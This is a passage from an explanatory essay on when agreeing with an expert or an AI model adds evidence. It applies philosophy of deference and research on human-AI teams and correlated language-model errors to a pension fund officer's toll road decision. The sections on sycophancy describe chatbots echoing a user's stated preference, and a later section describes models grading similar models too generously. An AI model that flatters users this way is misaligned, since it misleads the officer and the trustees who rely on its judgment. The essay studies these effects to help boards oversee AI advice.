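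Suppose a forecaster predicts a cold day and several sensible people believe him because they know his record. They would have believed him just as readily if he had predicted a warm one, so on this forecast they are non-discriminating reflectors. Even if they know no meteorology, they may be good at telling which meteorologists to listen to, an ability Coady calls meta-expertise. If they are, their trust gives a stranger some reason to listen to the forecaster too.

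Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument persuasive and applies it to climate science. Even if most climate scientists believe that humans are warming the planet because of a few colleagues' work, these scientists are well placed to recognise which colleagues are competent. A layperson can therefore treat the scientists' choice of whom to believe as evidence.

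Coady extends the idea to rumours. He thinks a rumour usually gains credibility as it spreads, because people tend not to repeat implausible ones. Alexandra is unconvinced, because a group with false beliefs will find false rumours plausible if they fit those beliefs, and he gives the medieval libels against Jews as an example. But he accepts that Coady's claim holds in some settings, and cites research going back to the 1940s which found that workplace rumours tend to be accurate and to become more accurate as they circulate. Colleagues have a stake in the truth of such rumours, several of them usually know relevant facts, and everyone learns who is unreliable.

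This looks more like a reminder to apply Goldman's condition to the whole process than a refutation of it. Passing on a rumour adds some evidence if people would have been more likely to stop a false rumour than a true one, and so does trusting a forecaster if people would have been more likely to distrust a bad one.

### Lackey on autonomous dependence

Jennifer Lackey reached a similar conclusion from the debate about disagreement between "epistemic peers", people with roughly equal evidence and roughly equal ability to assess it. Christensen and Lackey (2013), in their *Introduction* to a volume on the subject, say she challenges the common assumption that several peers who disagree with you count for more than one only if their beliefs are independent of one another.

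In her chapter, Lackey distinguishes two kinds of complete dependence. In the autonomous kind, the follower exercises some agency by assessing how reliable the source is, watching for signs that something is wrong, and comparing what she hears with what she already believes. In the non-autonomous kind, she accepts whatever the source says, much as a very young child does with its parents.

Alves and Posselt illustrate this with three food analysts and a pizza that may have made someone with coeliac disease ill. Catarina tests a sample and finds gluten, while Daniel tests it and finds none. Abigail did not see the tests but sides with Catarina, whose work she knows and trusts. Lackey thinks Abigail's opinion carries weight of its own even though it rests entirely on Catarina's. Abigail knows enough about food analysis to have rejected an absurd result, and she has evidence that Catarina is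 good at the job. Lackey also thinks it matters that Abigail takes responsibility for the result by asserting it herself. Taking responsibility seems a weaker reason on its own. A manager who must answer for a decision has a reason to check it, but the trustees gain information only if she actually checks it.

Lackey agrees that Abigail's opinion would add nothing if she merely parroted Catarina, but says we don't need a principle about dependence to explain this. Someone who would believe anything Catarina said is not forming beliefs rationally, so she was never a peer. Lackey also distinguishes blind trust in one statement from blind trust in everything a person says. Abigail may take Catarina's word about the pizza without checking and still be ready to stop trusting her if Catarina started making strange claims.

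### Barnett's exam and his chickens

Barnett's reply to Lackey begins with a student cheating in a logic exam by looking at the answers of three friends who are equally good at logic. Anna wrote "not-p", while Beth and Chad wrote "p". The majority favours p at first, but the student then remembers seeing Chad copy from Beth, so the two matching answers no longer outweigh Anna's.

Lackey would say that if Chad copied blindly, he was not a peer. Barnett answers by distinguishing rationality peers, who are equally likely to form rational beliefs, from accuracy peers, who are equally likely to form accurate ones. Chad is not Beth's rationality peer, but if he copies all her answers, he must be her accuracy peer. Boards tend to judge managers by results, much as someone marking Chad's exam would judge him. If a manager copies the model, her results will look as good as the model's, so the board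 needs to know about the copying to see why her agreement adds no information.

In his second case, nobody copies anyone else. Dawn judges a chicken's sex by its head movements, while millions of other people go by how it struts. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. A chicken walks past, and Dawn judges it female while the millions judge it male. Barnett argues that an onlooker should think the two sexes about equally likely. If Dawn were absent, the onlooker should be 90% confident that the chicken was male, whether one person had used the strut method or millions had.

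Barnett argues that the extra millions add no information because we could have predicted their agreement. Blind trust and influence can't explain it, since everyone here is rational and nobody has copied anyone. On his account, a second person's opinion depends completely on a first person's if, before learning either, we could be certain that the second would hold it if the first did. The test applies beforehand because afterwards we know what both of them concluded. The result also varies with what the assessor knows, so an officer's opinion could be informative to one trustee and redundant to another who knows the officer better.

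The account gives sensible results when Chad checks Beth's work. If he reviews every answer he copies but never changes one, his agreement is as predictable as before and adds no information. If he has a 50% chance of finding and correcting each mistake, his agreement does add information. Similarly, suppose a model recommends 100 proposals, of which 80 are good. An investment officer who rejected half the bad ones and none of the good ones would approve 80 good proposals and 10 bad ones, so her agreement would raise the chance that a proposal is good from 80% to 89%.

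A second opinion can be unpredictable and still add no information. In another of Barnett's examples, Chad rolls a die and writes the opposite of Beth's answer if it lands on six. Otherwise he copies her. Nobody can be sure what he will write, but someone who already knows Beth's answer learns only about the die from his. Copying from more people doesn't solve the problem. Someone who adopts the majority view of three reliable friends may well be more accurate than any of them, but she adds nothing for a person who has already heard all three. The same would be true of an officer who put each proposal to three AI models and reported the majority answer to trustees who had already seen all three answers.

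Barnett also warns against labelling a whole person dependent or independent. Suppose Beth writes her confidence beside each answer, and Chad copies her when she is 90% sure but works the problem out himself when she is less sure. His agreement then adds information only on the problems where she is less sure. A busy officer might reasonably treat a model's recommendations the same way, and her trustees would need to know whether she had copied a given proposal or worked it out herself.

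### Vetting the model but not its answer

A manager might test a model thoroughly and then accept its toll road valuations without examining them. Whether she is right to do so is a separate question from what the trustees learn when she says she agrees.

On Goldman's argument, trustees who already know how reliable the model is learn nothing about a particular toll road from the manager's agreement with it, because she would have followed a wrong valuation as readily as a right one. Coady would answer that she may be a good judge of models even if she is a poor judge of toll roads, in which case her trust in the model should raise the trustees' confidence. Lackey would count her reliance on the model as autonomous if she really assessed it and still watches for trouble, and would therefore give her opinion some weight of its own.

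Barnett discusses almost exactly this case, in which Chad checks Beth's reliability but not her answer, and his treatment seems the best of the four. If we don't yet know whether Chad judged Beth reliable, his agreement shows that he probably did, and this supports her answer. If we already know that he did, we can predict his agreement, so it adds nothing. His approval of Beth would support her answer just as much if he fell ill and missed the exam.

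Some invented numbers illustrate how large the effect can be. Suppose the trustees can't tell whether the model they bought is right 90% or 70% of the time, and think the two equally likely. For them, a recommendation to invest means an 80% chance that the proposal is good. The officer now tests the model. She would approve the better model nine times in ten and the poorer one three times in ten, so her approval makes it 75% likely that they have the better one. That raises the chance that a recommended proposal is good to 85%. Without looking at any proposals, she has helped the trustees more than the officer in the running example, whose agreement raised the chance only to 83%.

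But she has helped them only once. When the next recommendation arrives, the trustees start from 85%, and her agreement doesn't change that. If she agrees with 200 recommendations, they still have only one piece of evidence. They would do better to ask for her test results, which would also let them see whether the test was any good.

Her later agreements can still be informative if she remains willing to stop trusting the model. If she would notice that an update had made it worse and would then stop following it, the trustees can also infer from each agreement that she has seen no sign of a decline.

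The same is true if she trusts the model on some matters and not on others. Suppose 60 of its 100 recommendations to invest concern infrastructure, of which 54 are right, and 40 concern start-ups, of which only 26 are right. If she endorses only the infrastructure recommendations, 90% of those she endorses are right, compared with 80% overall. This satisfies Goldman's condition even though she has checked none of them. However, once the trustees know the model's record in each sector, they can apply her rule themselves, and her endorsement becomes redundant again.

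All these calculations assume that the trustees see the model's recommendation and the officer's opinion separately. Often they will receive one document in which she has already combined the two. Pilditch and colleagues examine a similar arrangement, in which a third friend, Danny, hears both storm predictions and passes on only his own conclusion. Danny's report is weaker evidence if the first two friends read the same forecast, but the usual method cannot calculate how much weaker. Someone has to supply that figure by assuming how well Danny allowed for the overlap. Trustees who see only the officer's recommendation would likewise have to guess how much of it came from the model.

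## The difference between deferring and mirroring

A manager who tested a model before trusting it is deferring to it, while one who never considered whether to trust it is mirroring it. Both may sign the same papers, and some managers are harder to classify.

### Four managers who agree with the model

Suppose the model recommends buying the toll road, and four managers recommend buying it too.

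One manager checked the model's record on past purchases, found it better than her own and has followed the model ever since. She has judged the model rather than the toll road. This is deference, because a poor record would have led her to decide differently. But if she always follows the model, she may have had no reason to stop, or it may be that nothing would make her stop. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, says that he would believe his weather forecaster if she were confident of snow, but would conclude that she was crazy if she were confident that it would rain eggplants. A manager who would sign a recommendation to buy a road that had closed is no longer deferring in any useful sense. And if the vendor has replaced the model since she checked its record, she assessed a different model, and she can move from deferring to mirroring without changing anything she does.

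Another manager reads the model's argument and is persuaded. She has judged the argument, and may hardly be relying on the model. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* explains why with the example of a sprinkler that sometimes runs at night. Knowing that it is night makes a slippery pavement likelier, but not if you already know the sprinkler is on. In the same way, someone who fully understands an argument learns very little from finding out who made it. Yudkowsky concedes that this requires being able to follow the argument, and that an authority is more likely to know of counterevidence the argument leaves out. Few managers can follow every step of a valuation. The manager may see for herself that a growing town will bring more traffic but take the population figures on trust, so her decision is part judgment and part deference.

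A third manager assesses the toll road alone and never looks at the model's recommendation. Her judgment is independent but not necessarily good, because she has ignored evidence that may be more reliable than her own assessment. She would have ignored the recommendation even if it had been against the toll road.

The last manager accepts the answer and then makes up reasons for it. She is mirroring the model, because she has judged only what will sound convincing. A colleague might also accept the answer first and send the trustees an identical memo. But the colleague would be exercising judgment if she then looked for reasons and would have rejected the answer had she found none. The order of events doesn't matter as long as the search for reasons could have failed.

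### The case for always following the model

Some doctors now argue that AI should treat patients without human involvement. In August 2026, JAMA published a commentary by Ezekiel Emanuel and Vinod Khosla. According to *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, a physician's cautious reply, they believe AI alone may soon provide better care than either physicians or physicians working with AI. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, who doubts that anyone with chest pain wants a language model to treat them. He may be right about what patients want, but their preferences don't show which arrangement would save more lives.

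A similar argument for the pension fund would run:

1. The officer owes her pensioners the best decision available.
2. The model is right more often than she is.
3. She cannot tell which of its recommendations are wrong.
4. So she should always follow it.

If the officer with the 200 proposals had chosen her 20 overrides at random, about 16 would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one and only about four would have done the reverse. She would have been right about 148 times, compared with 160 for the model.

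### Does she owe a good decision or her own?

Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, argues that deferring can itself be an exercise of judgment. She adapts Joseph Raz's theory of political authority to belief. I may treat someone as an authority if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what that person believes than by working it out myself. That person's belief then replaces my other reasons on the question rather than adding to them. Zagzebski calls this pre-emption and says that self-governance requires it. If deferring can be an exercise of judgment, it is much less persuasive to reply that the officer owes her pensioners her own judgment as well as a good result, which is roughly the position under section 173.

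On this view, an officer with good grounds for trusting the model should stop weighing her hunches about toll roads against its answer. In her book *Epistemic Authority*, Zagzebski adds that the reason to believe an authority does not depend on what the authority believes. If the authority had believed the opposite, I would have had reason to believe that instead. Such a believer is almost Goldman's non-discriminating reflector, but Zagzebski is asking what that person should believe, not what others can learn from that person's agreement.

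Replacing one's own reasons with an authority's opinion, called pre-emption, can also waste information. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) objects that pre-emption gives especially bad results when the person and the authority already agree. If a manager and a model are each 80% accurate and judge independently, she can be 94% sure of a proposal they both favour. If the model's opinion replaces hers, she can be only 80% sure. She would invest either way, but perhaps a different amount. *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) concludes that we should neither always add an authority's opinion to our own reasons nor always replace our reasons with it.

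### More accurate at what?

Models can outperform professionals. *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomized experiment in car lending in which algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher loan profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky, complicated ones, which weakens the case for reserving hard cases for humans.

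But a better average does not justify the word "always". Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, propose that to defer to an expert is to prefer making any decision with the expert's opinions instead of your own, as if you had granted a power of attorney. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust:

E<sub>you</sub>(X | E<sub>expert</sub>(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

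E is an estimate, X is any quantity and t is any threshold. If the officer learns only that the model's forecast is at least 20,000 cars a day, her own estimate should be at least 20,000. The same must hold for every other quantity and threshold.

Dorst and colleagues also prove that deferring to an expert in this sense means expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than your own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. The share of right answers is only one such measure. A model that is right on 160 of 200 proposals could still lose money for the fund if its 40 errors included the largest purchases.

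The power-of-attorney test also rules out bad advisers that a rival principle allows. The rival principle tells you to adopt the opinions an expert would have after learning that its opinions were the expert's. Dorst and colleagues imagine an adviser who always gives an 80% probability to the wrong one of two possibilities. The adviser could work out which possibility was real after learning that these opinions were the expert's, so under the rival principle you can count as deferring to someone you know is mistaken. The adviser fails the power-of-attorney test because nobody with money at stake would let them place the bet.

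Most real deference, they add, is local. You defer to a forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. The officer might defer to the model on traffic forecasts and still decide for herself whether a fund with pensions to pay next year should tie up money in a road for thirty years, because the model's forecasting record is little evidence of how well it would judge that question.

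### What the officer knows and the model lacks

If she cannot tell when the model is wrong, she presumably knows nothing relevant that it lacks. Elga distinguishes deferring to an adviser's information from deferring to her judgment. Suppose his forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain, but he has been secretly seeding the clouds. He shouldn't adopt her 5%, and he shouldn't ignore her either. He should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser treated this way a guru (not Goldman's kind) and one whose opinion you adopt as it stands an expert:

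Expert: P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H)

Guru: P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H | X)

P is your own probability, P′ the adviser's, and X whatever you know that she doesn't.

If the officer hears from a seller that the toll road needs resurfacing, she can often give the model that fact and see whether its recommendation changes. She would still be deferring to its judgment, but not relying on its information alone. This works less well if she can't put what she knows into words, or doesn't know what the model has already taken into account.

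Without help, people are bad at judging how closely to follow an algorithm. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, in *Management Science*, describes experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people averaged their own forecast with an algorithm's in fixed proportions, whether or not they had useful information that the algorithm lacked. They therefore followed it too closely when their private information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem, and a board could easily require its vendor to disclose its model's inputs.

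Private information sometimes improves decisions. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese small-business lender that automated its decisions in 2021 and brought loan officers back in mid-2023. The officers see the model's recommendation, interview the applicant for about half an hour and make the final decision. In 2024, their changes to the model's recommendations raised profits on average. The gains were larger when the officers' notes covered matters such as family support or the story behind a lawsuit, and smaller when the borrower came from the officer's home town or the officer was probably tired. The study covers only approved loans, so it leaves out good customers whom the officers turned away. In radiology, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not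 improve radiologists' performance on average, whereas contextual information did.

An officer with no private information may still have reason to doubt a particular answer from the model. If two friends split the bill for a modest dinner and one says $28 each while the other says $280, the one who said $28 can reasonably stay confident. Elga's rule is that when you disagree with someone, your confidence that you are right should equal the chance you would have given yourself beforehand of being right in a disagreement of that kind. If that chance is 50%, he calls the other person your peer. The officer was right on 10 of the 20 proposals where she overrode the model, so by this standard she is its peer on those proposals. But she had seen its recommendations first, so we can't tell from this how often she would be right if she decided before seeing them.

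The officer can't tell from the disagreements alone whether she is a better judge than the model. She also needs to know how the proposals turned out. Elga imagines two friends judging a long series of horse races without learning the results. If one of them assumed he was probably right each time they disagreed, he would become very confident that he was the better judge without having learned anything about who was.

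Half her overrides were right, whereas only a fifth would have been right if she had chosen them at random, so she has some ability to tell when the model is wrong. But overriding helps only if she is more likely to be right than wrong, so her skill has not yet benefited the pensioners.

### Do people with AI beat AI alone?

Early researchers worried more that people would ignore algorithms' advice than that they would defer to it. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) cites a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, which showed that people avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. This became known as algorithm aversion. In 2019, Logg and colleagues found that people in other settings gave advice more weight if they thought it came from an algorithm. Neither result shows that executives generally defer to AI or generally reject it.

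A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, mostly with AI that predates chatbots, compared people and AI working together with each working alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the combination performed 0.46 standard deviations above the better of the two when the person was better, and 0.54 below it when the AI was better. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. The researchers suspected that people who were worse at the task were also worse at knowing when to trust the AI.

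In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison, which is a demanding test because the researchers pick the better performer after seeing the scores. Results were better in experiments that divided the work between person and AI, though other features of those experiments could explain this.

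In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined how the losses arise, using more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. They were only slightly able to tell good advice from bad. Because the AI was right in most disagreements, these rates imply that people ended up right in about 52% of them. Adopting the AI's answer every time would have made them right in about 62%.

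In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that chose between a model's answer and a human one by how confident each was. On questions about knowledge, long documents and deception, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 68.9%, and the majority answer of human volunteers scored 49.9%. The rule raised the score only to 69.3%. The people were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence was little help in identifying those questions.

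These volunteers were not investment officers, and people who know a field sometimes do better. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question AI recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. According to the Management Science introduction, people and the algorithm together did better than either alone in all four arrangements tested, and gained most when people overrode the algorithm because they had noticed a contradiction in it. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* reports that doctors and language models diagnosed over 2,000 cases separately, and that simulated groups combining the two outperformed either alone.

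The evidence supports a strong presumption in favour of following a more accurate model when the officer has only her own reading of the same papers to go on. It gives much less support to following the model when she has interviewed the seller.

### What the board loses either way

If the manager should always follow the model, the trustees could follow it themselves and save her salary. They might still need her to choose the model, decide what to ask it and watch for errors. But a manager who only defers may not keep watching for long. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model in which better AI gives people less reason to stay attentive, so an excellent system can produce worse joint results than a mediocre one. Berger and colleagues also warn that people who routinely take AI's advice may lose the skill needed to challenge it.

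The board also loses a second opinion, which is valuable when its mistakes differ from the model's. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), small groups of people scored 62.5% and a model scored 65.3%, but they tended to get different questions right. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored about 77%. A board can't try to capture that gain if its manager has stopped forming opinions, though nobody in the study found a way to capture much of it.

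A deferring manager can still reassure people. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, ran an experiment with a large European savings bank. Involving a human adviser did not improve the AI's investment advice, but it made customers more willing to take the advice, especially on riskier investments, and they ended up better off. Trustees should be wary of finding their own officer reassuring, because the officer may also have added nothing to the AI's advice.

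Demanding independence can also lead to worse decisions. Suppose a manager judges all 200 proposals without seeing the model's recommendations and is right on 70% of them, with errors unrelated to the model's. If her decision is final, the fund gets 140 right decisions instead of 160, and the 20 extra mistakes fall on its pensioners.

The trustees can avoid that by asking for her independent opinion without making it the decision:

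| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She agrees with the model | 112 | 12 | 124 |
| She disagrees with it | 48 | 28 | 76 |

The model is right 90% of the time when she agrees with it and 63% of the time when she disagrees. The trustees should therefore usually side with the model, but her disagreements show them which 76 proposals need another look. If they give those to a second person who is also right 70% of the time, again independently, and accept that person's answer, the fund makes about 165 right decisions, more than it would by following the model alone, even though both people are less accurate than the model.

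Berger and colleagues tested this arrangement by recombining decisions that people had already made. The arrangement beat giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall, and needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. But the tiebreakers were less independent of the AI than those in the example. They sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements when it was right and rejected its answer in only 47% when it was wrong. At those rates, they would do about as well as someone who always took the AI's answer. The tiebreakers had not seen the AI's advice, so they can't have copied its mistakes.

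## How a shared model makes separate opinions agree

Berger and colleagues' tiebreakers made many of the AI's mistakes without copying them, so people must have other reasons for agreeing with a model. If the investment officer and the model both recommend buying the toll road, at least five histories could explain it. The arrows in this table mean "influences":

| What happened | How the opinions arose | What could make both wrong |
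|---|---|---|
| She copied the model | road → model → officer | Any mistake by the model |
| Both used the same data | road → seller's traffic count → model and officer | A bad count |
| Both learned the same methods | textbook → model and officer | A flaw in the textbook method |
| The case was easy | road → model; road → officer | Two unrelated mistakes that happen to coincide |
| The model echoed her | road → officer → model | Any mistake by the officer |

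The manager and the model may agree for more than one reason at once. If the manager copied the model, or the model echoed her, the trustees have received one opinion twice. When both rely on the seller's traffic count, each can catch the other's arithmetic errors but not an error in the count itself.

### Common causes and juries

In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) distinguish causal dependence, where one opinion affects another, from probabilistic dependence, where knowing one opinion helps predict another. A common cause can make opinions probabilistically dependent even when neither affects the other. For example, sunny weather might make every juror more lenient, so learning that one juror favours acquittal raises the probability that another does too, even if they have never spoken. According to the common cause principle, if two things don't affect each other,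 any correlation between them disappears once we account for all their common causes.

The truth is usually one of those causes, and agreement that comes from it is harmless. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that opinions are fully independent in Goldman's conditional sense if the truth is their only common cause and no opinion affects another. They think real groups seldom meet these conditions. Only the easy case in the table meets them.

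This matters for the argument that many heads are better than one. *Jury Theorems*, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, traces that argument to mathematical results about how often majorities are right. In the best-known result, published by Condorcet in 1785, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and approaches certainty, if every voter is right more often than not and the voters' errors are independent given the truth.

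Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem about majority votes allows for misleading evidence. A problem is easy if the evidence points most people towards the truth, and hard if it points most people away from it. For example, a team of doctors may all wrongly conclude that a woman is not pregnant because they rely on the same false test result. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the share of problems that are easy, and adding more voters can't raise it above that share.

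Suppose a fund has sound evidence for 80% of its proposals, and each adviser is right on 90% of those. The evidence for the other 20% is misleading, and each adviser is right on only 10% of them. One adviser is then right on 74% of all proposals, a majority of three on 78%, and a majority of a thousand on 80%. If the advisers' errors were independent, a majority of a thousand would almost never be wrong. Extra advisers help the fund read its evidence correctly, but only new evidence, such as a fresh traffic count, can help with the misleading cases.

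### Who is echoing whom

Chatbots tend to agree with their users. This tendency is called sycophancy. One likely reason for it is that developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often like to hear that they are right. If the officer writes "I think we should buy this road, do you agree?", the model's agreement may reflect her opinion more than the road's merits.

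Even partial sycophancy can make a model's approval much weaker evidence that a proposal is good. When the officer states no preference, the fund's model approves 80 of the 100 good proposals and 20 of the 100 bad ones. Suppose she tells it each time that she wants to buy, and it then approves half of the proposals it would have rejected. It now approves 90 of the good ones and 60 of the bad. The likelihood ratio of its approval falls from 4 to 1.5, and a trustee who doesn't know how she phrased her questions won't notice.

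The officer in this case formed her own view, and a board that accused her of mirroring the model would have the direction of influence wrong. But if she is wrong, the model's agreement now makes her error seem confirmed. The board may be able to settle the matter by checking the chat log to see whether she stated her view before the model gave its own.

Trustees can also cause this problem. If a trustee pastes the officer's memo into a chatbot and asks whether it is sound, the model receives the officer's conclusion along with her evidence. It would be better to supply the figures without the recommendation, or to ask for the strongest case against buying.

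Sycophancy also differs from the other causes because it pushes each person who uses a model towards the answer she already favoured, while shared training pushes them all towards the same answer. Two officers who lean in opposite directions could both consult the same model and feel that it had confirmed their views.

### Asking the same model again

A cautious trustee might put the toll road to the officer's model again and find that it gives the same answer. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much such repetition is worth. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 openly available models to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, much like the question of how many cars will use a new road. They split the error of each answer into three parts:

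error = μ + c + u

Here μ is the model's overall bias across all questions, c is the further error it tends to make on this particular question, and u is the variation from one run to the next. Averaging N runs gives an expected squared error of:

μ² + A + B/N

A is the variance of c across questions, and B is the average variance of u. More runs shrink only the last term. In the typical model, A made up about 91% of the variance, so averaging could remove little of it. Averaging thirty runs reduced the typical model's error by 1.7%. If the runs' errors had been independent, with no consistent direction, it would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%.

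Fortuna and Bertalanič also let copies of a model see one another's answers and revise their own. After two rounds, disagreement among the copies had fallen by 93%, but the error they shared had barely changed. A board that watched copies of a model reach a consensus could easily mistake it for progress toward the right answer.

These were fairly small models working without extended reasoning, so the percentages may not hold for the models boards use. The algebra still applies, because averaging can't remove an error that every run makes. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) also tested stronger models, drawing 50 answers per question, and found that a model could give the same answer almost every time and still be wrong. In one set of results on graduate-level science questions, 48% of the highly consistent answers were wrong.

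The trustees can still learn something about the first run from a second one. If they ask a neutral question and the recommendation changes, the officer's wording or chance probably produced the original answer. If it stays the same, they have some reason to rule out sycophancy, but hardly any new evidence about the road.

### Asking another vendor's model

Consulting a model from a different company instead would help the trustees less than they might expect, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. In another set of 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the figure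 was 42%, against 13% by chance. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, chose the same answer on more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong.

Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models made more similar errors. They compared 130 models, using a measure that adjusts for accurate models agreeing more by chance. A board that replaces both its models with stronger ones can expect fewer mistakes, but it shouldn't assume that each model has become better at catching the other's remaining errors.

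A standard formula from survey statistics converts correlated errors into a number of independent votes. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of r, they are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated how many independent votes nine models from seven families were worth. The models judged whether one sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli checked their answers against the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, but fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli estimates that panels of people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes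 across three sets of similar questions.

In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, two runs of one model had errors correlated at 0.91, so by the formula they counted as 1.05 independent votes. Answers from two different models correlated at 0.59 and counted as 1.26. A second model therefore added about a quarter of an independent vote, about five times as much as a second run of the same model. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, reports that 21 combinations of model and prompt counted as about 2.6 votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 across families, so a new family added more than a new prompt.

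Question difficulty, which can make all judges err together, explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Kohli measured difficulty by grouping questions according to how much people disagreed about them. Fortuna and Bertalanič are more cautious about causes, and note that shared training text, the wording of the questions and mistakes in the answer key could all produce correlated errors.

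The size of the effect also depends on how researchers score the answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six laboratories on 41 questions. When at least one model missed a question, a majority of the models missed it 47% of the time under one scoring method and only 14% under another. The models' errors were positively correlated under both methods.

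Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model in a panel is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including leading models of mid-2026. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, compared with the 2.3% predicted from their pairwise correlations. Voting could not have produced the right answer on those problems, because no model gave it. But the result rests on just 17 problems, and a faulty answer key would produce the same pattern.

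### Why a different vendor may not shrink the blind spot

A board that consults two models will miss a bad proposal if both approve it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show that this depends on how often each model errs as well as on how similar their errors are. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and those errors have correlation r, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is:

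p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each approve 20% of bad proposals, and their errors correlate at 0.36. Both will approve 9.8% of the bad proposals. If the board replaces one with an equally good model from another vendor and the correlation falls to 0.26, both will approve 8.2%. But if the replacement approves 25% of bad proposals, with the correlation still at 0.26, both will approve 9.5%, and the board loses almost all the benefit of switching.

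Gorbett and colleagues found something similar in 15 openly available models. They read the models' judgments of true and false claims from their internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A vendor's name is therefore a poor guide to which second model to buy. A board would do better to test candidates on past proposals and count how many bad ones both models accept.

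They also describe a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A trustee could ask each model whether traffic will exceed 20,000 cars a day and, in a separate conversation, whether it will stay at or below that number. If both models say yes to both questions, she knows before the road opens that they share an error. But if both wrongly say yes to the first question and no to the second, their answers are consistent, and she can't tell that they are wrong.

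If a board uses a model to mark the officer's memo, that model may also give it too high a mark when she drafted it with a similar model. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers, and all nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice test.

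### Questions with no single right answer

Many of a board's questions, such as which strategy to pursue, have no single correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. Pairs of answers from different models had average similarities in meaning between 0.71 and 0.82, on a scale where answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

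Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, 2026) object that any two answers to one request will resemble each other more than answers to unrelated requests. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas still scored above 0.8 for similarity, the level that Jiang and colleagues treated as a sign of convergence. The original pairs passed that level two to three times as often, so the objection explains only part of the effect. Neither team compared the models with people, who might also give similar answers. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers, which is useful to a board that wants options more than a verdict.

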